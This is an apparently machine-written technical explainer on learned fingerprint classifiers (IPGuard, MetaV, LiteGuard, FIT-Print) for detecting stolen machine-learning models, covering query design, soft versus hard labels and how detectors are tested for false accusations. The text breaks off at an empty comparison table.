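# Learned fingerprint classifiers for detecting stolen models, and how they are tested for false accusations

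## Model theft, fingerprints and false accusations

Model fingerprinting tests whether one machine-learning model is a copy of another by comparing their answers to the same inputs. A company might use it after training a model, selling access to it, and later finding a rival product that behaves much like its own. The company's model is the *protected model*, and the rival's is the *suspect model*. The company normally cannot inspect the suspect's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. It can only send inputs, called queries, and read the answers. It uses the answers to decide whether the suspect is a *stolen model*, which somebody derived from the protected model without permission, or an *independent model*, which another developer trained for the same task without using the protected model or its outputs. A learned detector makes this decision with a classifier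 trained on the answers of models of known origin.

### Routes of theft

The most direct way to steal a model is to take its weights. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), which introduced an early fingerprinting method for image classifiers, mentions insiders who sell a model to a competitor, malware, social engineering, and side-channel attacks, which infer a model's details from the behaviour of the hardware it runs on. A thief who has the weights can change them before putting the model online. Fine-tuning continues the training for a while. Pruning deletes the smallest weights to shrink the model, for example so that it fits on a phone. Both can change the model's answers on some inputs while leaving it nearly as accurate as before.

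In *model extraction*, an attacker queries the protected model as any customer would, records the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe an iterative process in which the answers to early queries guide the choice of later ones, so that the attacker needs fewer in total. The copy may have a different architecture and entirely new weights. But as Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, it is trained to match the protected model's labels, while an independent model is trained to match the correct ones. These labels differ wherever the protected model is wrong.

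Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and much of it is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The same post accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In the same month OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied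 parts of that effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Unlike counts of accounts and exchanges, which measure traffic to the protected model, fingerprinting examines the finished suspect model's answers, so it needs no record of who queried what.

### Fingerprints and decision boundaries

A *fingerprint* is the record of a model's answers to a chosen set of queries, which the owner uses to recognise the model later. (Cao and colleagues also count the queries as part of the fingerprint, while Lukas and colleagues use the word for the queries alone.) A watermark is a signal that the owner embeds in the model during training, for instance by adding abstract images with assigned labels to the training data. The owner takes a fingerprint from the finished model without changing it, so fingerprinting does not reduce accuracy and also works for models that the owner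 cannot retrain.

Many schemes build their queries from *adversarial examples*. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions by label, and its *decision boundary* is the set of points where two labels tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a cat, with a small calculated change that moves it across the boundary, so that the classifier labels it "dog". Two models with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy can have quite different boundaries, because training starts from random weights and ends with different weights each time. Inputs near the boundary are therefore more useful for identifying a model than ordinary photographs are.

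### Counting matching labels

Learned detectors replaced a simple count of matching labels. In IPGuard, the owner generates 100 inputs near the protected model's decision boundary, records the label the model gives each one, and sends the same inputs to the suspect model. If the suspect returns the same label on *m* out of *n* inputs, the matching rate is *m/n*. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, the owner treats the suspect as probably pirated, which Cao and colleagues consider a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps to sue. The count uses only the *hard label*, the class that a model ranks first.

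To make one query, the method picks two labels *i* and *j*, starts from an image that the model assigns to *i*, and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

ReLU(Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ − Zᵢ),

where Z is the model's raw score for a label, *t* runs over all the other labels, and ReLU(s) is the larger of 0 and s. The expression reaches zero once label *j* beats label *i* by at least *k* and no third label beats *i*. So *k* sets how far past the boundary the query lies. If it is too small, mild fine-tuning flips the label and a stolen copy escapes. If it is too large, independent models start giving the same label. Cao and colleagues found good values by trial. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, later derived lower and upper limits for the distance, though they still had to estimate the quantities in those limits from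 finite pools of pirated and independent models.

IPGuard clearly separated the copies it was tested on from independent models on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Cao and colleagues made 15 fine-tuned, retrained or pruned copies of one classifier and 80 independent models, 50 of them with the same architecture as the original. The copies matched the original on 71% to 100% of the queries, and the independent models matched it on 0% to 9%. They did not test extraction, in which a copy is trained on the protected model's labels. Lukas and colleagues re-implemented the method from its 2019 preprint and found that extracted copies matched on 17.61% of queries on average, barely more than the 16.29% for independent models.

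Lukas and colleagues then built better queries. They trained 18 copies and 18 independent models, and kept only the adversarial examples that misled the copies in the same way as the original and mostly failed on the independent models. On unseen models, the gap between copies and independent models widened again to about 30 percentage points. But independent models still matched on more than half of the queries, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. This is partly because many queries pair look-alike classes, and a model that misclassifies a cat will most likely label it a dog. The threshold for calling a model stolen also rose with the size of the permitted change to an image, from 63% for the smallest to 87% for the largest, so a suspect model that matched on 70% of the queries would be judged stolen at the smallest setting and independent at the largest.

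### Why independent models agree

Any threshold has to be higher than the resemblance between independent models, which is already large. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that two classifiers trained in the same way on separate data agree about as often as each is correct, so two models with 95% accuracy would agree on roughly 95% of test inputs. Independent models also tend to be wrong on the same inputs. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites measurements on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, in which the chance that two models are both right or both wrong was about 0.25 higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each right 75% of the time, independence predicts a chance of 0.625, so an excess of that size would raise it to about 0.875.

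Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, put this in terms of accusations. Suppose the owner sends one randomly drawn ordinary input and accuses on a match. An independent model then goes free only as often as the two models disagree, which at 95% agreement is one time in twenty. They propose querying only inputs that the protected model gets wrong, and in their tests this simple rule performed about as well as the best existing schemes. They also proved that a single such query clears an independent model with a probability of at least

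(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α),

where δ is the rate at which the two models disagree over all inputs, α the protected model's accuracy and α′ the suspect's. The bound is weaker than it looks. If agreement roughly equals accuracy, as in *Distributional Generalization*, then δ is about 1 − α′ and the bound drops to about zero. The rule may still work well in such a case, but the proof gives no assurance that it will.

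For language models too, shared mistakes alone cannot establish copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more in their errors when they are individually accurate, and when they share a developer or a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question on a Colombian law benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Distillation might account for some of that overlap, but a plausible wrong answer would produce it too.

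### False accusations, accidental and arranged

Missing a theft harms the owner, but a false accusation can harm an innocent developer very publicly. In July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper online about an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei language model, Pangu Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Huawei's laboratory issued a denial the next day, saying that it had developed and trained the model independently. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compared the two models' weights, so its method is not a query-based detector, but its argument has a similar form. Most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.7, and this pair was a clear outlier. The strength of that evidence depends on how often independent pairs produce outliers.

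False accusations arise in two ways that need different tests. In *accidental resemblance*, the owner acts in good faith, but the suspect model happens to answer like the protected one because both developers used similar data, architectures or methods. Running the detector on many independent models shows how often this happens. In a *false claim*, the accuser arranges the evidence so that an independent model passes for a stolen one. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint for language models computed from the weights together with a chosen input. Without changing either model's weights, the attack searched for inputs that raised the similarity score until Qwen1.5-7B looked highly similar to the unrelated Llama2-7B. A low rate of accidental accusations does not protect against false claims, because that rate describes inputs that were not chosen to incriminate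 a particular model.

### Measuring the errors

Fingerprinting in general comes with no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, as Godinot and colleagues stress, so confidence in a detector has to come from experiments. Three measures recur in these experiments. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of independent models that the detector flags as stolen. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of stolen models that it flags. Both rise as the detection threshold falls, so many papers report the *TPR at a fixed FPR*, which is the TPR when the threshold is set to keep the FPR at or below, say, 5%. The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

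Suppose a detector gives four stolen models the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Of ten independent models, three score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.45, and the other seven score below 0.40. With a threshold of 0.60, the detector flags three of the four stolen models and falsely flags one independent model, a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 10%. The owner must raise the threshold above 0.80 to avoid any false accusations, which lowers the TPR to 50%. The stolen model scores higher in 36 of the 40 possible pairs of a stolen and an independent model, so the AUC is 0.90. Despite this high AUC, the detector misses half the thefts if the owner accepts no false accusations in the sample. Ten independent models are also too few to distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 5%, because each model counts for ten percentage points.

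Lukas and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for IPGuard on retrained copies and 1.0 for their own queries. But Cao and colleagues observe that the AUC is 1.0 whenever every stolen model scores higher than every independent one, even if the gap is narrow, and a narrow gap may close when new models are tested.

The FPR also depends on which models researchers count as independent. Cao and colleagues included classifiers with the same architecture and training data as the protected model, which is a demanding comparison. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses models derived from other base models as negatives, so equal FPRs from the two papers would not mean the same thing.

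### The parts of a learned detector

A learned detector follows the same outline as IPGuard but replaces the count with a trained classifier. The queries may be ordinary inputs, adversarial examples or inputs optimised together with the detector. The owner sends them to the protected model and to *reference models* that it has made or gathered, some stolen and some independent. It records the answers either as hard labels or as *soft predictions*, the full vectors of class probabilities.

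The next component is a trained scorer. In some detectors, such as MetaV, it is a *verifier*, a classifier that takes a suspect model's answers and returns a score for "stolen". In others, it is an *encoder*, a network that condenses a fingerprint into a short vector, so the owner can compare two models by the angle between their vectors. Before testing the suspect, the owner uses models known to be independent to set a threshold on the score.

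The last part is a test on independent models that were not used to train the scorer or set the threshold. The scorer learned to recognize independent models only from the owner's reference models, so if those all share one architecture, for example, the test should include innocent models with other architectures.

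## Queries, labels and soft predictions

A trained scorer's only evidence is the suspect model's output, so the amount of evidence depends on which inputs the owner sends and how much of each output the model returns.

### Kinds of query

The simplest queries are ordinary inputs, such as photographs from the protected model's test set. They take almost no work to prepare and look like normal traffic, but each one provides little information. If a suspect model gives the expected label 95% of the time in a ten-class task, its label on one photograph carries at most 0.45 bits of information, less than half as much as a fair coin toss. The misclassified inputs that Godinot and colleagues recommend usually provide more, because there are nine possible wrong labels and only one right one. Finding these inputs takes only a set of labelled examples and the protected model's answers to them.

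Adversarial queries take more work, because the owner must calculate the pixel changes from the protected model's weights. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) use a single pattern of small pixel changes that flips the protected model's label on most images. They send each image with and without the pattern and record both answers.

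The image from which a query is built also affects how well the fingerprint works. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) optimises queries in groups, so that the protected model gives a consistent answer within each group while independent models give scattered ones. In one test, the thief had turned a stolen image classifier into an object detector. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.993 when the queries started from photographs but 0.126 when they started from random noise. An AUC of 0.126 means that the method usually ranked independent models above stolen ones. Godinot and colleagues combined two kinds of query by starting IPGuard's adversarial search from images that the protected model misclassified, which raised IPGuard's true-positive rate by ten percentage points.

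Other detectors optimise the queries together with the verifier. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts with an adjustable input and feeds it to the protected model, to stolen reference models and to independent ones. A small verifier scores each output. Training then adjusts both the input's values and the verifier's weights so that the stolen models score closer to 1 and the independent models closer to 0. The resulting query need not lie near a decision boundary or resemble a natural image, because it only has to produce different outputs from the two groups. But the query may depend on a peculiarity of the few reference models used in training, in which case it will not work on new ones.

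More queries improve detection up to a point. *IrisFP* (2026), which uses adversarial queries, reports results for one network on small images of clothing. The AUC was 0.838 with 20 queries and 0.963 with 200, and using 800 queries improved it by less than a further 0.8%.

### Levels of access

Suppose two models classify the same photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox. Model A assigns the three classes probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and model B assigns them (0.55, 0.05, 0.40). What an owner learns depends on the service:

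| The service returns | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | cat | cat |
| Top label and its probability | cat 0.70 | cat 0.55 |
| Top two probabilities | cat 0.70, dog 0.25 | cat 0.55, fox 0.40 |
| All probabilities | cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05 | cat 0.55, dog 0.05, fox 0.40 |

The second and third rows are forms of *top-k* access, in which the service returns the *k* highest probabilities. Papers do not always distinguish the first row from the second, although the second includes a probability, which can differ between models that return the same label. A service might also return the top few labels in order without probabilities, or the raw scores from which the model calculates the probabilities.

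A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and others return only text. An owner with text-only access can send the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* proposes, but this can take many queries. If two tokens have probabilities of 52% and 48%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of five percentage points, which is larger than the difference between them. Multiple-choice questions bring language models closer to label-only classifiers. *Stemma* (2026) uses only the option that the suspect model picks, and rotates the order of the options so that a tendency to choose the first one, for example, is not mistaken for agreement.

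### What a label leaves out

Models A and B give the same top label, but the absolute differences between their probabilities are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, which sum to 0.70 out of a possible 2. Their second most likely labels also differ. Model A's is dog, and model B's is fox, with a higher probability. Such differences depend on details of training that the top label usually doesn't reveal.

A detector such as LiteGuard's verifier can use this difference. It multiplies each probability by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose training has produced weights of 0 for cat, 4 for dog and −4 for fox, because the protected model and its copies tend to give "dog" a higher probability than "fox" on this image. Model A's sum is then 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69, and Model B's is −1.4, which gives 0.20. If both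 services return only "cat", the owner must enter (1, 0, 0) for each, and both models score 0.50.

More information does not always provide more evidence of copying, because the owner can interpret a difference of 0.70 only by knowing how far copies and independent models usually are from the protected model. If copies stay within 0.2 of it on this image and independent models range from 0.5 to 1.0, then 0.70 suggests independence. If fine-tuning often moves a copy by 0.7 as well, the difference does little to distinguish a copy from an independent model.

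### What the thief trained on and what the detector reads

Soft predictions can be used both to steal a model and to detect the theft. The protected model may have returned them to the thief, who trained the copy on them. Later, the suspect model may return them to the owner, who feeds them to the detector. Either can happen without the other, since a thief can train on full probabilities and then run a service that returns only labels, or train on labels and run a service that returns probabilities.

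Whether a copy is trained on soft predictions or labels affects how much it inherits from the protected model. The soft prediction (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) indicates that the image is a cat, that "dog" is the next best answer, and roughly how close the two are. Training on it pulls the copy's boundary between cats and dogs towards the protected model's. The label "cat" leaves out the last two pieces of information, so a copy trained on it may put the boundary elsewhere.

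Godinot and colleagues measured the effect using detectors that read only labels, to keep the type of detector input the same. At a false-positive rate of at most 5%, IPGuard detected 64% of the copies trained on probabilities and 12% of those trained on labels. Their own method, which queries misclassified inputs, detected 78% and 46%, respectively. Returning only labels to customers may therefore make copies harder to recognise, even if it also makes copying harder.

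Soft predictions do not guarantee that a detector will catch a distilled copy, whether they are used to train the copy or to test it. Geng and colleagues trained students to match the full output distribution of a pet classifier and tested six detectors on them, with AUCs ranging from 0.36 to 0.73. MetaV and LiteGuard, which use output vectors, reached only 0.36 and 0.60, although LiteGuard had a perfect AUC on fine-tuned and pruned copies of the same classifier. The two papers used different data, copies and independent models, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

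### How few probabilities are enough?

Peng and colleagues tested how much of the suspect's output their encoder needs. They limited the suspect's output to its top *k* confidence values and measured how much more similar the stolen models were to the protected model, on average, than the independent models were. The gap remained at *k* = 1, grew with *k*, and levelled off at *k* = 3. The top three values summed to 0.9996 on average, so the other classes could add little.

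The paper describes the suspect model as returning "its top-k confidence values", which at *k* = 1 still means one number. It nonetheless treats *k* = 1 as hard-label access and concludes that even a hard label can disclose information about the whole decision boundary. The paper does not describe replacing that number with a constant, and it reports no separate test with labels alone, so the result is best read as evidence about a label with its probability.

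Whether a suspect model returns probabilities or only labels could matter a lot for this detector. Each fingerprint contains the model's outputs for an image before and after the owner adds the adversarial pattern, and Peng and colleagues expect the pattern to reduce a stolen model's confidence in its original label. Suppose the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The detector can measure the fall if the model returns that one probability, but if the model returns only the label, the detector receives "cat" both times and registers no change. Some images would still change label, so a label-only version might work, but the experiment does not show how well.

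Two more reasons count against treating *k* = 3 as a general rule. First, the paper reports a gap between averages but no error rates for the reduced outputs, and a detector's false-positive rate can rise while that gap stays visible. Second, the levelling-off point depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. Three values may include nearly all the probability from a confident classifier with few classes, but they could omit much of it from a less certain model with hundreds.

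### The same detector with labels and with probabilities

A fair comparison of access levels would keep the detector, queries and models fixed and change only what the suspect model returns. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have published this comparison for a trained verifier or encoder. The closest measurement is in *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which optimises the queries but applies a fixed rule to the answers.

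FIT-Print starts from a black-and-white picture with 256 pixels, such as a logo. The owner optimises 256 pairs of images so that the protected model's outputs encode the picture, one bit per pair. In one version, a bit takes one value if the angle between the output vectors for the pair's two images is below 22.5 degrees, and the other value if it is above. The owner accuses the suspect model if the share of its bits that differ from the picture is below 0.316.

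With full outputs, stolen models got about 2% to 4% of the bits wrong on average, and independent models about 57%. With top labels only, the averages were 22.7% and 36.9%. The gap shrank from more than 50 percentage points to about 14 because each bit now records only whether the label changed, whereas the angle between two full output vectors can take any value from 0 to 90 degrees. The gap shrank less, from about 47 points to 26, for a second version of the method, which measures how the model's uncertainty changes when parts of an image are hidden.

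Shao and colleagues report that, even with only labels, both versions caught every stolen model and accused no independent one. However, their label-only test left out stolen models that the thief had retrained for a different set of classes, because they considered these hard to recognise from labels. The label-only and full-output averages therefore cover somewhat different models.

The loss of probabilities also weakens the argument behind the threshold. The threshold of 0.316 was chosen to keep the probability of a false alarm to at most one in a billion, assuming that an unrelated model is equally likely to get each bit right or wrong. An average of 57% wrong bits is on the safe side of that assumption, but the average of 36.9% without probabilities is not. If each bit were independently wrong with a probability of 0.369, about 3.5% of unrelated models would fall below the threshold.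 This is only an illustration, since real bits are not independent, but it shows that reducing access can invalidate the guarantee even when a modest test produces no false accusations.

Comparisons between different detectors are harder to interpret. Geng and colleagues use only the classes that a suspect model reports, and measure how consistent those classes are within each group of queries. Averaged over several ways of modifying a stolen classifier, their AUC was between 0.89 and 0.91 on three datasets. MetaV, which reads output vectors, scored 0.75 to 0.87, and LiteGuard, which also sees more than the reported classes, scored 0.92 to 0.96. Since one did worse than the class-only method and the other did better, the design of the queries and the scorer evidently matters as well as the level of access.

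Using only the predicted classes also helps when the thief changes the task. The owner cannot directly compare an image classifier's vector of probabilities with an object detector's labelled boxes, but both outputs indicate which classes are present. Using only this information, Geng and colleagues obtained AUCs above 0.8 for all 18 combinations of dataset, original task and new task that they tested.

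### How soft predictions can mislead

The operator of the suspect model decides whether the service returns full probability vectors or only labels. An honest company may return only labels because its customers need nothing else, and a thief may do so to hide the copy, so the choice is not itself evidence of theft. But it creates a problem for an owner who has trained a verifier on full probability vectors. If the owner enters each label as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the verifier receives a kind of input that may not have appeared in its training data. It would be safer to reduce the reference models' answers to labels, train the verifier on those, and set a new threshold.

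Rounding the probabilities can have nearly the same effect as withholding them. Two models that return (0.996, 0.003, 0.001) and (0.996, 0.001, 0.003) rank different classes second, but at two decimal places both outputs become (1.00, 0.00, 0.00). Confident models lose the most information, because their smaller probabilities are the first to round to zero. Adversarial queries lose less when the suspect model is uncertain about them, because two or more classes then keep sizeable probabilities.

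A thief can also change the *temperature*, a number T by which a model divides its raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Raising T from 1 to 2 turns model A's (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) into about (0.54, 0.32, 0.14). The order of the classes stays the same, so the label and accuracy do too, but the absolute differences from the original sum to 0.33. That is almost half the distance between models A and B, without any retraining. If the service returns all the probabilities with enough precision, the owner can estimate T and reverse the change, because temperature rescales all the differences between log-probabilities by the same factor. A detector that compares raw probabilities is not protected against this change unless its training included copies at several temperatures.

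In language models, temperature also controls how much the text varies from one answer to the next. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that detectors comparing the text itself became less accurate as the temperature rose, while their own detector stayed stable. Their detector calculates how probable each token of the suspect's text is under the owner's models, so the suspect doesn't need to return token probabilities.

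The problems so far mostly help a thief, but similar *calibration* can hurt an innocent developer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.70. Two honest developers who calibrate their models on similar data may well end up with similar probabilities on many inputs. The resemblance is even stronger on very easy images, because good models all assign nearly all the probability to the correct class. Shao and colleagues deliberately produced such images to make independent models look alike.

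A trained verifier could also wrongly flag a model as stolen because of how it was trained. Suppose the owner trains all the stolen reference models on soft predictions and all the independent ones on hard labels. The stolen models may then give less extreme probabilities in general, and the verifier could separate the two groups by this alone. It might therefore flag an independent model whose developer used label smoothing, a common technique that gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability during training. To test for this, the owner would need independent models with a range of calibrations. Peng and colleagues varied their independent models' architecture, optimiser and training-data overlap with the protected model, but did not vary calibration separately.

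## Binary classifiers trained on models' answers

The reference models used to train a verifier largely determine which models it classifies as stolen. *MetaV* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make these reference models and train a verifier on their answers. The method is meant to work for any kind of network. IPGuard and similar methods need a decision boundary, which models that predict a drug dose or generate pictures don't have. MetaV requires only that all the models accept the same kind of input and return outputs of the same size.

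### Making the reference models

The owner makes copies of the protected model and changes them as a thief might. Pan and colleagues did this with a network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They pruned some copies, deleting 10% to 90% of the weights, or 1/16 to 15/16 of the filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern in an image). They fine-tuned others for ten epochs (passes through the training data), changing either the last layer or the whole network. They partially retrained others by filling the last layer with random numbers and then training in the same two ways. They also distilled the protected model into new networks, most with a different architecture. This produced 70 stolen models, though some of the most heavily pruned ones may have been too damaged to be useful.

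The paper recommends three sources of independent models. The owner can train fairly small networks on its own data, fine-tune public models on related public data, or add public models unrelated to the task. Unrelated models take little effort to add, but they are easy to tell from a copy. Training on them therefore does little to help the verifier distinguish copies from similar networks trained independently on similar data, whose developers are most at risk of a false accusation. For the skin-lesion test, Pan and colleagues assembled 70 independent models: 20 with the protected model's architecture, 40 with four other architectures, and 10 unrelated ones.

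### Training the queries and the verifier together

MetaV's queries start as arbitrary numbers in the shape of an image, and training adjusts them. The owner runs all the queries through each reference model and joins that model's outputs end to end. With 100 queries and seven classes, this gives a list of 700 numbers. The verifier, a small neural network with three layers, turns the list into two probabilities, p₊ for "stolen" and p₋ for "independent", which add up to 1.

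Call the protected model P, the stolen reference models S₁ to Sₘ, and the independent ones I₁ to Iₙ. Training looks for the queries and verifier weights that maximise

log p₊(P) + (1/m) Σ log p₊(Sᵢ) + (1/n) Σ log p₋(Iⱼ).

Each logarithm is close to zero when the verifier assigns a high probability to the correct answer, and strongly negative when it assigns a low one. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11, and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.30. The models that the verifier gets most wrong therefore have the largest effect on training.

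Using every reference model at every step would be slow, so each step uses the protected model, one randomly chosen stolen model and one randomly chosen independent model. The owner calculates how a slight change to each query pixel and each verifier weight would affect the sum, then adjusts them all slightly to increase it. This calculation runs backwards through the reference models, so the owner needs their weights. The owner does not need the suspect model's weights, because the queries are already fixed when the suspect is tested. Once the reference models existed, Pan and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps in a little over three minutes.

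To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the finished queries, feeds the joined outputs to the verifier, and declares the model stolen if p₊ exceeds a chosen threshold.

The objective is slightly biased towards accusation. It has one term each for the protected model, the stolen models and the independent models, and the first two both reward a high p₊. If the outputs carried no information about a model's origin, the verifier's best strategy would be to always answer p₊ = 2/3, which maximises 2 log p₊ + log(1 − p₊). A threshold of 0.5 would then classify every model as stolen. The owner can correct for this by using independent models to set the threshold, but should not interpret p₊ as the probability that a suspect is stolen.

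*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) had already trained queries and a classifier together to find backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misclassify an input. It also tested random noise as queries, training only the classifier. Random queries worked on simple images of handwritten digits but were unreliable on traffic signs and on a more varied set of photographs, where optimised queries did much better.

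### The test on 70 suspects

Pan and colleagues randomly split their 140 skin-lesion models evenly into training and test sets. On the 70 test suspects, MetaV had true positive and true negative rates of 100%. They do not state how many of the 70 were independent. Half of the 140 were, so a random split would put about 35 independent models in the test set, including roughly ten with the protected model's architecture and five unrelated to the task.

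The 100% true negatives follow from the way Pan and colleagues chose the threshold. To compare MetaV with four other methods, they set each method's threshold so that it flagged no independent model in the test as stolen, then counted how many stolen models it caught. Only MetaV caught them all, so its scores completely separated the stolen models from the independent ones. But an owner facing real suspects cannot choose a threshold this way, because it requires knowing which suspects are innocent.

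The paper also measures how much the exact threshold matters. At each threshold between 0 and 1, it takes the smaller of two rates, the share of stolen models caught and the share of independent models cleared, and then averages the results across thresholds. MetaV scored 0.86 and IPGuard, the next best, about 0.27. Part of that difference comes from the kind of score each method produces. Training pushes a verifier's scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves a wide range of thresholds that separate stolen models from independent ones, whereas the matching rates of copies and independent models can be close together even when the copies' rates are higher.

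A test with about 35 independent models cannot establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, such a test would still produce no false accusations about one time in six.

The random split also made the test easier than a real investigation. For a suspect with 40% of its weights pruned, the training half might have included versions with 30% and 50% pruned, and the independent suspects mostly had the same architectures as the independent models used in training. The perfect result therefore shows that MetaV can classify new models similar to those it was trained on, but not how it would classify an independent model with an unfamiliar architecture or a stolen copy modified in some other way.

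MetaV did at least as well on the two tasks that have no decision boundary, predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin and generating pictures of clothing. The threshold-averaged measure was above 0.98 for both. Each test again used 70 stolen and 70 independent models, divided in the same way.

### Fitting the models instead of the theft

A verifier *overfits* when it separates its reference models by differences unrelated to copying. MetaV is prone to this because training can change the queries as well as the verifier. Any two networks with different weights will give different outputs on some input, and the optimisation can search for such an input directly. If the protected model is a ResNet-18 and the only independent reference model is a DenseNet-169, another common image architecture, the search may find an input that distinguishes the architectures. The verifier will then classify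 both reference models correctly but falsely flag an independently trained ResNet-18 as stolen.

More reference models make such accidents less likely, because a query has to separate all the stolen models from all the independent ones. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), another paper on finding backdoors, trained its classifier on 4,096 small networks and used ten queries. Pan and colleagues used about 70 networks and 100 queries. They found that MetaV improved steadily as they added reference models, and they did not report when adding more stopped helping, if it did.

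Training time limits this approach. A fingerprint verifier works for only one protected model, so each owner has to train a new set of stolen models, whereas a single backdoor detector can check many networks. Pan and colleagues used only small images because they estimated that training just over 100 models on ImageNet would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware.

### LiteGuard's snapshots and separate verifiers

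Yang and colleagues designed LiteGuard for owners who can afford only a few reference models. It differs from MetaV in two main ways.

LiteGuard gets extra reference models from *checkpoints*, the snapshots of a network's weights that developers routinely save during training. In 2019, Kolouri and colleagues noted that researchers knew little about how to create artificial variety among models, although they could do so for images by rotating or cropping them. Kolouri's team created variety by switching off random parts of their networks. Checkpoints are a more natural source, and they take almost no extra work to obtain once a model has been trained. For an image classifier that trains for 600 epochs, LiteGuard takes a snapshot every 20 epochs from epoch 400 onwards. It labels the protected model's snapshots "stolen" and the other models' snapshots "independent".

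Networks give nearly random answers early in training, and late snapshots are almost identical to the finished model. In tests on two tasks, starting to collect snapshots in the middle of training gave the best AUC, and starting very late was worse than starting very early. Adding checkpoints also improved MetaV.

Still, ten snapshots of one network are less informative than ten separate networks, because they share an architecture, a random starting point and training data. This is a more serious drawback when they serve as examples of independent models than when they serve as examples of stolen ones, since a fine-tuned copy also continues from the protected model's weights. The snapshots show how one developer's model changed over time, but not how other developers' models differ from it.

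The second change is to the verifier. Instead of one network for all the queries, LiteGuard gives each query its own small verifier, the weighted sum described earlier, and trains each pair separately from the others. For a query *x* and its verifier *v*, training minimises

0.5 ℓ(v(P(x)), 1) + 1.0 ℓ(v(S(x)), 1) + 1.5 ℓ(v(I(x)), 0),

where S and I are a stolen and an independent model drawn at random at each step. The function ℓ is the *cross-entropy loss*, equal to −log *v* if the correct answer is 1 and −log(1 − *v*) if it is 0. Minimising it is the same as maximising the logarithms in MetaV's objective, but the weights are different. The protected and stolen models together now count for 1.5, as much as the independent model, so LiteGuard does not share MetaV's lean towards accusation.

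At verification, the owner averages the scores from all the queries and accuses if the average exceeds a threshold.

The separate pairs greatly reduce the number of values that training fits at once. Let N be the number of queries, d the number of values in each query, and c the number of outputs. If MetaV's verifier has L layers with H units in each hidden layer, Yang and colleagues count

N·d + N·c·H + (L − 2)·H² + H

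jointly trained values for MetaV, and d + c for each LiteGuard pair. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, d is 3,072 and c is 100. With 100 queries and the three-layer verifier that Pan and colleagues used, MetaV fits about 1.3 million values together, and each LiteGuard pair fits 3,172.

A single pair can still overfit, because even 3,172 values are many for a handful of networks. Averaging a hundred pairs helps only if they make different mistakes, so that each mistake has little effect on the mean. If every query reflects the difference between ResNet and DenseNet, adding more queries of the same kind makes the average more consistently wrong.

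### One trained model on each side

Yang and colleagues compared the methods using extremely small training sets. The stolen set contained only the protected model, with no fine-tuned, pruned or distilled copies, and the independent set contained one other model. LiteGuard also received the checkpoints of both models. The test used 91 stolen models and 100 independent ones. The stolen models were the protected model itself, which was also in the training set, and 15 copies for each of six kinds of modification. The independent models in the image task had nine architectures.

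The table gives the AUC for all the stolen models together and for the distilled copies alone.

| Task | MetaV, all | LiteGuard, all | MetaV, distilled | LiteGuard, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
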